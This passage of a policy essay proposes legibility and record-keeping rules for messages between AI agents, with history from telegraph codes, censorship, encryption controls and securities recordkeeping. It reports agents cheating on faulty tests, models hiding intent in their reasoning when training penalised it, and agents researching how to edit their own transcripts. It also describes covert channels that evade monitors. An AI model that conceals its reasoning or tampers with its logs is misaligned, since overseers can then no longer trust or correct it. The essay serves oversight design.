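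A readable channel also carries warnings. When honest agents in the networks posted that the test was faulty, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent. In smaller teams, one warning cut the number of cheats from 61 in 80 to 12, and a second cut it to 2. After the system had accepted a cheat, warnings were much less effective, and 82% of agents cheated anyway.

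### Rules that punish wording

One training experiment suggests that penalizing companies whose agents write about breaking rules could lead the agents to stop writing about it without behaving much better. Vaid describes a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, in which a monitor could catch agents cheating on programming tasks by reading their reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, agents under strong training pressure kept cheating but hid their intent in their written reasoning, so anyone who judged them by that reasoning alone would have thought they had improved.

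That experiment was about a model's private reasoning. The results might differ for messages between agents, because an agent that stops mentioning a plan to its partners has more trouble getting their help. But the agent could still refer to the plan by an innocent-sounding name.

If a regulator fined a company each time an agent's message mentioned getting around a safeguard, the cheapest response would be to train the agents until such messages stopped. Even a company that did no training could test several models and keep the one flagged least often, which might be the one whose messages revealed the least. The regulator would then lose some of its best evidence even as its statistics improved.

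Penalties for unreadable form seem safer, since they don't depend on what the agent admits. A company can block a vector message or return an undefined abbreviation to its sender without discouraging candor. But a heavy penalty for undefined terms could push agents to put the meaning of a term like CLEAN_NULL into an ordinary word such as "fine", which no search for new terms would find. It would be better to make new terms easy to register and penalize only companies that refuse to explain them.

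For misconduct, the law should penalize what agents do and treat their messages as evidence. A legislature could also reduce the penalty when a company reports a violation it found in its agents' messages, to give companies a reason to keep readable logs. Agents could still learn to hide misconduct. Vaid also cites a 2026 study by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues in which models learned to conceal cheating when training penalized only their final actions, and the concealed cheating carried over to new tasks.

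The rule could also forbid developers from using an inspector's readings as a reward or penalty in training. Developers could still use the readings to find a fault and correct its cause, for example by repairing a test that rewarded cheating. To enforce this ban, a regulator would have to examine how a company trains its models, which is much more intrusive than reading the messages the models send.

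## Laws that restricted codes and encryption

Governments have regulated the form of people's messages since the nineteenth century, though they have no record of enforcing a legibility requirement on AI agents. Telegraph conferences, wartime censors and radio regulators wrote rules about codes. Governments later tried to control encryption itself, and debate over such controls continues in Britain and the European Union.

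### Telegrams in plain and secret language

Early in the twentieth century, international regulations sorted telegrams into three classes. The New Zealand Gazette's *International Telegram Transmission Rules*, printed in 1907, gives the definitions. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Class | Definition | The buying agent's report |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language | Makes "intelligible sense" in one of eight listed languages, including Latin | SUPPLIER CONFIRMED DELIVERY THURSDAY |
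| Code | Pronounceable words of up to ten letters that don't form intelligible phrases | BELOMATUR |
| Cipher | Figures or letters with a secret meaning, and words that fit neither class above | 40718 22956 |

The rules for international telegrams applied to all senders. They allowed codes under certain conditions, and the price depended partly on whether a telegram was classed as plain language. Most businesses used codes to save money, since they paid by the word and one code word could replace a sentence. A clerk classified each telegram by looking at its text. Trade abbreviations such as "fob" and "cif" still counted as plain language, so the test took into account what ordinary commercial readers could understand.

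Between Australia and New Zealand, senders could also use Japanese written in English characters, if it was "guaranteed to be without secret meaning". Few clerks could have checked this, so the rule relied on the sender's word, backed by another rule that let the office demand proof of identity. A regulator that accepts a company's glossary of its agents' terms would similarly be relying on the company's word.

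Codemakers soon exploited the definition of code by selling five-letter words that customers could join in pairs and pay for as one. Telegraph offices argued over which words were pronounceable. The International Telecommunication Union, which now oversees these treaties, says in *International Telegraph Conference (Paris, 1925)* that a 1925 conference set up a committee to study code language. A conference in Brussels approved new rules in 1928. *Code Telegrams*, a newspaper report from Auckland, gives the revised definition, which included real words "not used with the meaning normally assigned to them".

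This definition covered words with a private meaning only where they failed to form intelligible phrases, so a coded telegram that read like an ordinary sentence still counted as plain language. Both of the buying agent's Thursday sentences would have counted as plain language too.

Governments kept the right to use secret language and could stop private telegrams they thought dangerous. They also promised, in a convention that ITU reproduces, to "insure the secrecy of messages". Clerks could therefore check a telegram's form but had to keep the message confidential. The three classes of language remained in the General Post Office's *Telegraph Regulations (Revision of Cairo, 1938)* (1938), but the contents of ITU's *Telegraph Regulations (Geneva revision, 1958)* (1959) list only plain and secret language. In 1988, after most customers had moved to other services, governments merged the telegraph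 and telephone regulations into one set of general principles.

### Wartime censors

In both world wars, governments banned private codes in international cables. British and American censors exempted official traffic, and they allowed some published commercial codebooks because they could look up what the code words meant. Censors found violations by reading the messages. At its peak in the Second World War, the US Office of Censorship had more than 14,000 employees.

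That office also stopped innocent material that could easily hold a code, such as crossword puzzles and chess games played by mail, without having to show that any particular puzzle contained a message. A canonical form likewise removes places where agents could hide information. The office closed in 1945, and few people would have accepted such a system in peacetime.

Censors also reworded cables, as a paraphraser would now. The best-known example is probably a story about a cable from Sweden to New York that read "Father is dead". A British censor changed "dead" to "deceased", and the reply was "Is father dead or deceased?" Futility Closet's *Followup* (2016), a post on a website of historical curiosities, quotes the story from an older account of the First World War. The passage gives no names or date, so the story is best treated as an anecdote.

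If the story is true, the censor exposed a code with only a hunch to go on. Nothing in the original cable suggested a code, and the evidence came from the receiver, who couldn't use the new wording. An inspector who rewrites agents' messages could watch for similar replies, such as a scheduling agent asking which of two equivalent phrases the buyer meant, but agents that expected rewriting would learn not to ask.

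John Pryor, a British prisoner of war, hid naval information in letters home that passed German censors. His son Stephen told KCUR (2013) that Pryor took the first letters of words in groups of three and looked them up in a memorized three-dimensional table. If each group gave one character, a 300-word letter could hide 100 characters. The code affected the wording, since British officials warned relatives that some of these letters would read strangely.

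Other prearranged signals left almost no trace. *Voices of the Codebreakers* reproduces a British submariner's instructions to his parents in case the enemy captured him. "My Dearest Mother" at the top of a letter meant that he had destroyed his confidential books. "Love, Godfrey" at the end meant that a mine had sunk his vessel, and "Best Love, Godfrey" meant depth charges. A censor could not have learned these meanings from the letter itself.

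### Amateur radio

The closest rule still in force applies to amateur radio operators in the United States. Section 97.113(a)(4) of the federal communications rules forbids them to transmit "messages encoded for the purpose of obscuring their meaning" (text from FindLaw). Licensed amateurs accept many restrictions in return for free use of valuable radio frequencies.

An older, stricter international rule required "plain language" and limited messages between countries to technical tests and personal remarks too unimportant for the public network. A 2003 conference replaced this with a ban on encoding messages to obscure their meaning, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) brought the US rules into line (Federal Register, 2006). The new wording suits digital radio better because it allows data that nobody can read by ear, as long as anyone with the right software can decode it.

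The test therefore depends on the sender's purpose. Amateurs may compress a message to save airtime, even though the result looks much like an encrypted one. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, some transmissions may use a digital code that the rules don't specify, provided the purpose isn't to obscure meaning. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) applies the same condition to spread-spectrum signals, which occupy a wide band of frequencies.

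A purpose test would work badly for vector messages. Researchers built LatentMAS for speed and accuracy, not secrecy, so its agents would probably pass the test even though nobody can read their messages. A legibility requirement therefore has to cover whether people can read the messages, as well as the motive for using them.

In 2019, New York University asked the FCC to extend its ban on encrypted amateur radio messages to messages that others can't "readily" decode over the air (American Radio Relay League [ARRL], *FCC Asked to Clarify Amateur Rules Governing Encrypted or Encoded Messages*, 2019). ARRL, the hobbyists' national association, asked the FCC to dismiss the petition, arguing that the proposed reading was vague and could weaken the ban on encryption (ARRL, 2019). The proposal was vague, because "readily" depends on the listener's equipment and skill. A law for AI agents could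 avoid some of this vagueness by specifying who must be able to read the messages and what tools they may use.

Signals that control satellites and model craft are exempt, according to Quiz Forge, a study guide for the license exam. The satellite exception is for security, since a stranger who could imitate the commands might take over the satellite. The wording of a rule for one of the US personal radio services was broader. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Sec. 95.183 Prohibited communications* barred "messages with hidden meanings" but allowed "10 codes", the familiar phrases such as "10-4". An operator who used an innocent phrase as a private signal broke that rule, but a listener could not have known.

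Enforcement relies heavily on other amateur radio operators. Anyone with a receiver can listen, stations have to give their call signs at least every ten minutes, and volunteers report apparent violations to the FCC. The commission can then warn or fine the operator, or take away the license. Agents communicating inside one company have no outside listeners. A regulator could partly address this by letting every business in a transaction see the messages that affect it, but outsiders still wouldn't see the messages that each business's agents exchange privately.

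The FCC also has milder powers that would work well for AI agents. When the agency needs to check compliance, its officials can order a station to stop using an unspecified code, restrict its use, or keep a record "convertible to the original information". A regulator could give similar orders to a company whose agents produced unexplained data, without imposing the same burden on everyone else.

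### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a chip that would encrypt telephone calls while leaving the police a way in. Its standard for the technology, adopted in 1994, was voluntary. The administration hoped that government purchases would make it common. The chip, known as Clipper, worked like this:

1. Every chip had its own secret key. Two government agencies each held one half of a copy.
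2. Two telephones agreed on a temporary key for a call and encrypted the conversation with it.
3. The chip also sent a 128-bit "law enforcement access field". It contained the temporary key, encrypted with the chip's own key, along with a serial number and a 16-bit checksum.
4. The receiving chip refused to decrypt the call unless the checksum was valid.
5. Police with legal authority read the serial number, got both halves of the chip's key, and used it to recover the temporary key.

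In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way around step 4. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a sender could try random fields until the receiving chip accepted one. This took about 42 minutes on average. The call would work normally, but the field would give the police nothing useful. People could also encrypt a message with other software before it reached the chip, and the police would find out only when they tried to listen.

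Few customers outside government bought the telephones, and the administration had abandoned the chip by 1996. The chip's weakness is relevant to any scheme in which agents attach readable labels to unreadable messages, because software can check that a label is present and correctly formatted without determining whether it describes the message.

### Export controls and code as speech

The United States also treated strong encryption as a weapon, keeping it on the munitions list until the end of 1996. Until then, exporters generally needed a State Department license for any product that could keep information secret, with exceptions for things such as banking equipment and software that only verified identity. From 1992, companies could export some mass-market software with 40-bit keys fairly easily, so many sold a weaker version abroad than at home.

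A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher used ordinary workstations to break one, which took eight days. The US government later allowed 56-bit keys on certain conditions, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine that broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours. In January 2000 the government let companies export most consumer products with keys of any length after a single technical review.

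Officials could see violations but could not reverse them. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, in 1991, and copies quickly spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without bringing charges. By then, MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book, which people could legally export and scan back into a computer. Code for connecting agents through vectors is already public, and regulators would have as little chance of recalling it.

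Courts also began to treat source code as speech. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, sued when the State Department required a license to publish an encryption program. A district court ruled in 1996 that the code was protected speech. An appeals panel held in 1999 that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and added that courts should also weigh what the code does.

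These cases would probably protect a researcher who published a program like LatentMAS. They offer much less protection to a company that used the program to order valves, because the law would restrict running it rather than discussing how to build it. The company could still argue that its agents' messages are its own speech, a question the encryption cases didn't settle.

### Licensing in France

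France controlled encryption inside its borders as well. It had classed cryptographic equipment as war material since 1939. A 1990 law eased this a little by requiring suppliers and users only to declare systems that verified identity or protected a message from tampering, but anything that kept a message secret still needed the prime minister's prior authorization. The rule covered ordinary users, but officials mostly dealt with suppliers, who had to submit their products for review. There is little sign that officials pursued many people for using PGP at home.

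In 1996 France tried a compromise that let people use strong encryption freely if they left their keys with an approved organization. In January 1999 Prime Minister Lionel Jospin said the law restricted encryption heavily without helping the authorities fight crime effectively. That March the government raised the limit on the keys people could use freely from 40 bits to 128. A 2004 law let people use encryption freely, though suppliers still had some duties to declare their products or seek approval for them.

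French law now relies more on demands for keys in particular investigations. Someone who knows the key to a message used in a crime can go to prison for refusing a lawful order to hand over the key. The authorities need a suspect and someone who has the key, but they no longer have to control every user's software. In March 2025 the National Assembly rejected a proposal to make messaging services give investigators access to encrypted messages.

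### Britain's order to Apple

Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can issue an order called a "technical capability notice" to a single operator. On 19 November 2026 a tribunal confirmed that the government had given one to Apple. Martin (2026) reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that the notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, a feature that keeps the keys to customers' iCloud data on their own devices. Apple therefore can't read the data, even when it receives a lawful request.

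Apple withdrew the feature from British users in February 2025, which Martin thinks effectively satisfied the order. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) recount in their judgment that the US Director of National Intelligence announced in August 2025 that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. Newspapers reported a new order weeks later. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim after circumstances changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. The judges haven't yet ruled on whether the notice is lawful and expect to hear that question in the first half of 2027.

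Apple advertised the feature, so the government didn't need to detect it. One notice was enough to get it removed from a whole country. A regulator could do the same to an AI company that openly sold a service for exchanging vectors.

The secrecy around the notice worked less well. The government argued that even confirming its existence would harm national security, but the judges said "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about it (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). A legibility requirement would work better as a public rule, because developers have to know about it when they design their agents.

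### Scanning messages in the European Union

The European dispute is about searching messages for child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's original 2022 proposal covered end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can decrypt. The temporary rules that the EU adopted in July 2026 let providers search messages voluntarily until April 2028, but exclude any message that is, was or will be end-to-end encrypted (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC*, 2026).

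Parliament added that exclusion. The European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive* records that 314 members voted to reject the rules and 276 voted to keep them, but rejection required an absolute majority.

Negotiators are also working on permanent rules. By late November they had provisionally excluded encrypted messages from them, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a summary by the privacy site anoni.net. They still disagreed about how widely providers could search everything else. Parliament wanted searches of particular suspects, with a judge's approval, while at least nine governments wanted to let providers look for known and new images and for adults grooming children.

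The provisional agreement then came into doubt. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reported on 2 December that Ireland, which was chairing the governments' side, had proposed dropping the explicit protection for encrypted messages. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning, in which software on a person's phone checks a message before it is encrypted. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026), by a campaigner and former member of the European Parliament, reported that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists had signed a letter against the plan. The negotiators meant to finish on 8 December, but Reuter thought it far from certain that they would.

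### Why some rules lasted

All of these rules worked best against codes that were easy to recognize. A clerk could see that "40718 22956" wasn't a sentence, and a radio amateur can tell when no published method decodes a transmission. Vector messages and encrypted text are just as easy to spot for an inspector with access to the traffic. The submariner's greetings looked ordinary, and none of these laws offered a dependable way to find such messages. The history therefore supports requiring messages to be legible in form, but gives little reason to expect that such a requirement would stop hidden messages. Inspectors of agents do have one advantage over the old censors, because they can re-run the sender from the same state and check whether it produces the same message.

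The narrow rules also lasted longer. The amateur radio ban is still in force, but the Clipper chip failed within about three years. Narrowness may be only part of the reason, though. French controls lasted for sixty years and American export controls for decades, when encryption mattered mainly to armies, diplomats and banks. Both governments relaxed their controls within a few years once ordinary people wanted to shop online. Amateur radio operators have had little reason to fight their ban, because they can use a telephone for private conversations.

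If that is right, a legibility requirement will be easiest to keep where unreadable messages offer little benefit, such as in orders and payments that suit a canonical form. It would be much harder to keep in research or software development if vectors made agents much faster or more capable. Licensing would help in those narrow settings, as it does in amateur radio, because the regulator would know who operated the agents and could stop them.

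### Agents' messages and their users' privacy

The strongest objections to restricting encryption rest on people's right to a private life. They apply only in part to an AI agent that makes purchases, because the agent has no private life. A government can require a company to make its software write clearly without silencing anyone.

But agents carry information about people who do have rights. When a patient's agent arranges an appointment with a clinic's agent, their messages may include a diagnosis, a home address and the reason the patient can't come on Thursday. The EU's temporary regulation notes that data about communications involving people usually count as personal data, and that permanent, indiscriminate monitoring of everyone's messages interferes with the right to confidentiality. A regulator that read all traffic between such agents would learn a lot about their users, even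 though no person wrote the messages.

The regulation also limits how providers may search text. Their software may detect patterns that suggest abuse, but must not be able to work out the substance of what people wrote. This makes European rules on scanning a poor template for checking agents, because an inspector has to try to understand a message to judge whether it is legible. However, the rules also require a person to confirm a suspicion about new material before the provider reports it, and a similar check would be sensible before acting on an alarm about agents.

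A legislature can reduce the conflict by regulating the form of messages separately from who may read them. The telegraph treaties did this by defining plain language and also promising confidentiality. A law could require a company to keep its agents' messages readable, but let the regulator open them only with a specific reason and perhaps a judge's approval. For routine audits, the company could provide messages about invented patients or remove names first.

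The separation is harder to maintain when an agent runs on its user's phone and the company never sees the messages. Checking those messages would mean inspecting the phone, which is very close to client-side scanning. The law could exempt personal agents, but two of them might then coordinate through messages nobody could read. I expect a legislature would accept that gap before software that reads everyone's private correspondence.

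### Readable messages over encrypted connections

Another argument against weakening encryption concerns security rather than privacy. Software makers left the weak American export keys in their products long after the controls had eased. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers and websites into using them. A rule meant to help American intelligence agencies in the 1990s had therefore put American users at risk two decades later. The EU regulation says, "Any weakening of encryption could potentially be abused by malicious third parties."

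Agents arguably need strong encryption more than most people do, because their messages can trigger actions without further human approval. A thief who could read a buying agent's messages would learn its prices. A thief who stole its keys might also be able to place orders in its name, much as a stranger might take over an amateur satellite.

A legibility requirement doesn't need weak encryption or a master key for the government. A messaging company such as Apple may hold no key to what its customers store, but a business that runs an agent controls the software that writes the message, so it can record the text before encrypting it. The receiving business can record the text after decrypting it, and an auditor can compare the two copies.

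A readable log would expose passwords unless they were handled separately. An agent could name the credential it needs and let other software supply it, so the log would show which account the agent used but not the password. Operators should also encrypt the stored messages and keep the keys where the agents can't reach them.

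## Rules that keep communications open to inspection, and how they would apply to agents

Keeping a readable copy at each end of an encrypted connection is an old practice. American brokers have kept copies of their business messages for decades, and telephone companies have had to build wiretapping capability into their networks since the 1990s. Rules like these let people encrypt but require a particular company to maintain access for inspectors. How well they work depends mostly on whether that company can read the traffic itself.

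### Wiretaps in the telephone network

Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) in 1994, when digital switching and call forwarding were making telephone lines harder to tap. The U.S. Code's *Assistance capability requirements* list four things a carrier's equipment must be able to do once the government has a court order or other legal authority:

- separate one subscriber's communications from everyone else's, so that the government can intercept them;
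- supply the data that identifies each call, such as the numbers involved;
- deliver both in a format that the government can send to its own premises;
- do all this unobtrusively, without exposing other customers' calls.

A carrier has to decrypt a message only if it supplied the encryption and holds the key. If customers encrypt a call with their own software, the carrier hands over the encrypted version. The same applies if the carrier supplied the software but only the customers' phones hold the keys.

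The statute also exempts information services and private networks, and does not let police dictate a carrier's designs or forbid a feature. The Federal Communications Commission later extended the duties to broadband and some internet telephony, and an appeals court upheld that extension in 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2009). Carriers generally have to pay for compliance on equipment installed since the start of 1995.

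As it stands, CALEA would do little about agents. Two agents inside one company usually communicate over a private network, and a company that offers agents to the public would probably count as an information service. Even if a carrier had to intercept agents' messages, it would deliver exactly what they sent, so the police could not read a vector message. A legibility requirement would also have to forbid some features, and CALEA withholds that power.

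Its division of labor is still worth copying. The company builds the capability in advance, and the government needs specific authority for each use. But a standing interception system attracts hackers. In 2024 American officials disclosed that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several carriers and copied information that police had requested under court orders. A national archive of agents' messages would be at least as attractive a target, which is a good reason to leave the records with the companies that make them.

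### How firms lost sight of their own traffic

Many companies inspect the traffic on their own networks to catch intruders, investigate fraud or find out why a program failed. Most of that traffic is encrypted with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that also protects websites. Under a common setting in version 1.2, a client chose a secret and encrypted it with the server's long-term public key. A company could copy the matching private key to a monitoring device and decrypt traffic as it passed, or recordings of it months later, without changing how the server or client worked.

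TLS 1.3, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2018, removed that setting. Each connection now uses temporary keys that both sides can discard afterward, so a thief who steals the server's long-term key can't read previously recorded traffic. This property is called forward secrecy. *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise* (Souppaya, Wells and colleagues, 2025) explains that the same change stopped the companies' monitoring devices from reading the traffic. Companies had to stay on the older version or find another method.

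A group representing banks had asked the IETF in 2016 to keep the old method, but the design was nearly finished. Engineers later proposed an optional extension that would have let a third party decrypt a connection, but the working group could not agree to adopt it. Opponents argued that a feature built for data centers would spread to the public internet, where governments or employers could use it to watch people.

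In 2018 the European standards body ETSI published a variant of TLS 1.3, first called eTLS and then Enterprise Transport Security. The server reuses one key for many connections and gives a copy to the monitoring device. An unmodified TLS 1.3 client can connect to such a server. A field in the server's certificate discloses the arrangement, but a client that doesn't check the field won't notice. The IETF objected to the original name, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned people not to use the protocol, because it looks much like TLS 1.3 but gives up the forward secrecy that TLS 1.3 provides.

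America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a narrower approach. It worked with equipment makers to show that a company can monitor its own data center while still using TLS 1.3, and staff from JPMorgan Chase and U.S. Bank contributed. One method reuses a server's key for a limited time and then destroys it. In another, the server exports each connection's temporary keys to a secure store. In a third, a device in the middle decrypts the traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again. The guidance is voluntary, and NIST's *Now Available*, which announced the final guide in 2025, limits the methods to servers in data centers that the company controls.

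Companies can also log messages on the server, which has to decrypt them anyway, and many do. But an intruder who takes over the server can alter its log, whereas a separate device on the network keeps a record the intruder can't reach. A log that agents can reach has a similar weakness, and some agents in the July 2026 incident researched how to edit their own transcripts. The system that records agents' messages should therefore run outside the agents' control, with its own credentials.

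Banks had built their controls around a side effect of one encryption setting, and they spoke up late. Similarly, a law that required companies to capture agents' messages by a particular technical method could become unworkable the next time a protocol changed. A safer law would require a complete, readable record and let companies decide how to produce it.

### Brokers' messages

American securities rules come closer to a legibility requirement. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to keep every communication they send or receive about their business for at least three years, and to keep it easily accessible for the first two. On request, they must promptly give the SEC "legible, true, complete, and current copies". "Legible" here means that an examiner can read the copy, so a message in traders' slang satisfies the rule even if the examiner doesn't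 understand it.

From 2021 the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) brought cases against firms whose staff discussed business by text message and WhatsApp on their own phones. JPMorgan's securities arm and affiliates agreed to pay $200 million in December 2021. In September 2022, sixteen firms agreed to pay the SEC $1.1 billion, and the CFTC announced another $710 million in penalties against many of the same institutions. By January 2025 the two agencies' penalties totaled more than $3 billion, including $63 million from twelve firms that settled with the SEC that month.

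The campaign slowed after the agencies' leadership changed that January, and new cases became rare. In April 2025 FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, asked its members whether the record-keeping rules still suited the way people work. The scale of the penalties therefore depended heavily on who ran the agencies. A legibility law could likewise stay on the books while few firms expected anyone to enforce it.

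The SEC only had to show that employees had discussed business in a place the firm didn't record, which it could do by looking at a sample of phones. It didn't have to prove that any missing message concealed fraud. A law on agents could likewise make the unrecorded message itself the violation. The regulator would then only have to establish that a message existed and that the log lacks it, which would avoid most of the error-rate problems that affect any attempt to detect hidden messages.

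The SEC also waived or reduced penalties for firms that reported their own violations. The investment bank Qatalyst paid no penalty in 2024, and PJT Partners paid $600,000 in January 2025, while larger firms in the same group paid $8.5 million or more. A similar discount would make sense for agents, because companies will usually learn that their agents have found an unrecorded channel long before a regulator does.

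### A readable copy at each end

In each of these arrangements, inspection works where a known firm controls one end of the communication. A broker owns the account its staff are supposed to use, and a bank owns the server that decrypts its customers' traffic. A telephone carrier is in the middle, and CALEA doesn't require it to decrypt messages when it doesn't hold the key. A legibility requirement can likewise rely on a readable record at each end, so it doesn't need the old bans on encryption.

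For agents, each company would run a recorder, a program that stores every message with the time, the two agents' identities and a sequence number, and then passes the message on. At the receiving end, the recorder should sit directly in front of the model, because otherwise other software could add something to the message after the recorder had copied it.

Companies can use hashes to make these records hard to alter without detection. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text, and changing one character of the text gives a completely different hash. If each entry in the log includes the hash of the entry before it, deleting or editing an old message means that the later hashes no longer match. The company can send its latest hash to the other party or to a regulator once a day, which commits it to the history up to that point without revealing any of it.

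Short, standardized messages can be guessed from their hashes. The canonical record described earlier had only 8,000 possible versions, so anyone could hash all of them and look for a match. The recorder can prevent this by adding a random number to each entry before hashing it. The recorder has to choose the number itself, because an agent could use the choice to send a hidden message.

Comparing both sides' logs reveals a message that only one side deleted, but the logs would still match if both companies left out the same message. An auditor can check for this by comparing the amount of recorded text with the amount of network traffic. If the logs show 40 kilobytes of messages in an hour when the network carried 90 megabytes between the same two machines, the difference needs an explanation.

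### Who could be bound

Several companies are usually involved in one agent. A developer trains the model, a deployer gives it instructions and puts it to use, and a cloud provider rents out the computers. An operator may also run a directory or relay through which agents find and contact each other.

| Company | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The weights and training; prompts and replies if it also hosts the model | Anything done with weights that others have downloaded |
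| Deployer | Instructions, memory, tools, and every message sent or received | The internals of a closed model; the other side's private traffic |
| Cloud provider | Who rents the machines, how much they compute and how much data they move | Content that the customer encrypts |
| Protocol operator | Identities, times and sizes; content if it relays messages unencrypted | Messages that agents exchange directly |

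The deployer is the best candidate for the main duty because normally only it holds both the messages and the context that explains them. It also chose to let the agent place orders. But deployers are numerous, and many are small. A twenty-person importer can't write its own recorder, and it may not know whether the agents in a product it bought exchange text or caches.

Developers and sellers of agent software should therefore have a supporting duty to build in recording and to ship products with vector messages switched off. There are far fewer of them, and they know how their systems work. A developer that hosts a closed model can also re-run it.

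Cloud providers resemble the carriers covered by CALEA. They could tell a regulator which customer rented a machine, and preserve data when ordered to. Requiring them to read their customers' messages would be a mistake, because many couldn't do it and the attempt would undo the protection customers get from encryption.

Some protocols have no operator that a legislature could require to keep records. Agent2Agent, which Google published in 2025 and gave to the Linux Foundation, is a specification that anyone can implement, and two agents that use it can connect directly. A legislature could still require anyone who runs a directory of agents to list only those with a known owner. *How to Count AIs* calls this tie between an AI's action and a human principal "thin" identity, and warns that even a "single" agent is often an ensemble of instances running on several models. To serve a demand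 for records, a regulator needs only the owner's name, which is easier to establish than the number of agents.

### What a regulator could demand

Logs show everything the agents wrote only if the recorder caught every message. Code and configuration files show which routes exist between agents, including any that bypass the recorder. Test access lets an inspector check whether the log matches the messages actually sent. For example, the inspector could send a hundred harmless messages through the system at random times, then look for all of them in the log. If four are missing, the company has to find out why, even if it has documented the log as complete.

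The European Union already gives its authorities versions of these powers over some AI systems. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 74* of the AI Act, authorities get full access, including remotely, to a provider's documentation and its training and testing data sets when their work requires it. They can see source code only if they need it to judge whether a system complies, and only after testing and audits based on the provider's own material have failed or proved insufficient.

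That order of events suits a dispute about whether a hiring system is accurate, but it is a poor fit for a legibility requirement. Inspectors would want to start with the code that connects the agents, because it is the easiest place to find evidence of vector messages. A law could treat this code, which is often short and not very secret, separately from the rest of the system and let inspectors see it at the start.

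### Logs under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act is the nearest thing to a general duty to log what AI systems do. It requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs have to cover events that help identify risks, monitor the system after sale and supervise its operation. The article sets a minimum list of what to record only for certain biometric identification systems. That list includes when each use began and ended, which database the system searched and who verified the result.

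*Article 26* of the EU AI Act (European Commission text) requires deployers to keep the logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. *Article 19* (Mishcon de Reya's copy) places a matching duty on providers, and Article 21 lets an authority demand access to the logs with a reasoned request. These duties cover only logs under the company's own control. If a deployer rents an agent whose messages stay on the seller's servers, the deployer may hold almost nothing, so a legibility requirement would need to name one company that must hold the full record.

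None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the act's list of sensitive uses, which includes hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The rules were delayed partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards companies were meant to follow. By October they had published one standard, on quality management.

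Article 12 doesn't mention messages between agents, or require anyone to be able to read a log. Suppose a recruiter uses one agent to screen applications and another to rank them, and the first sends the second a cache. A log entry reading "14:02, screener to ranker, 147 MB" would record the transfer but not its contents. It is arguable whether that gives enough "traceability", and a court or a future standard would have to decide. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors already fall short where people and AI share the work, because they don't record who delegated what or whether anyone exercised oversight. This criticism would apply even more strongly to agents that delegate to one another.

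Companies may also struggle with the simpler duty of keeping records. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, finds that most mid-sized companies have policies on how long to keep records, but often can't show that the policies cover a given AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

### Evaluators and a registry

Three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI were before the US Congress in early December 2026, and none was law. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) in Transformer, a publication on AI policy. The act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has a different bill with the same short name, which deals with AI-generated abuse imagery (Office of Senator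 Mark Warner, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda Focused on Responsible Innovation, Workers*, 2026).

Bank supervision offers a precedent, since federal examiners work full time inside the largest American banks. An evaluator stationed at an AI developer could read agents' messages without taking copies off site, ask an engineer what a strange term meant, and watch a re-run of the model. That would deal with several obstacles to inspection, including secrecy about weights. But the evaluator would see how the developer's own agents communicate, and could not inspect the importer's agents, which run on the same model elsewhere, unless the developer hosted them and kept their messages.

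Warner's proposal for agents starts from the other end. The AI AGENT Act, introduced on 21 July 2026 as S. 5051, would give consumers the right to have an agent act for them on large online platforms. The agents' providers would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The June discussion draft, Warner (2026), in *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, defines a large platform as one with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in a month. Several of its provisions bear on agents' messages:

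- An agent must keep real-time records of what it does for a user and show them to that user on request.
- It may pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's specific permission, and the second agent then has the same duties.
- NIST must find or write standards for verifying an agent's identity and for records that others can audit.
- The FTC can remove a provider from the register for violations, and platforms can turn away agents whose providers aren't on it.

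The last power could matter most for enforcement because it works much like an amateur radio license. A legislature could add a sentence or two making readable messages a condition of registration.

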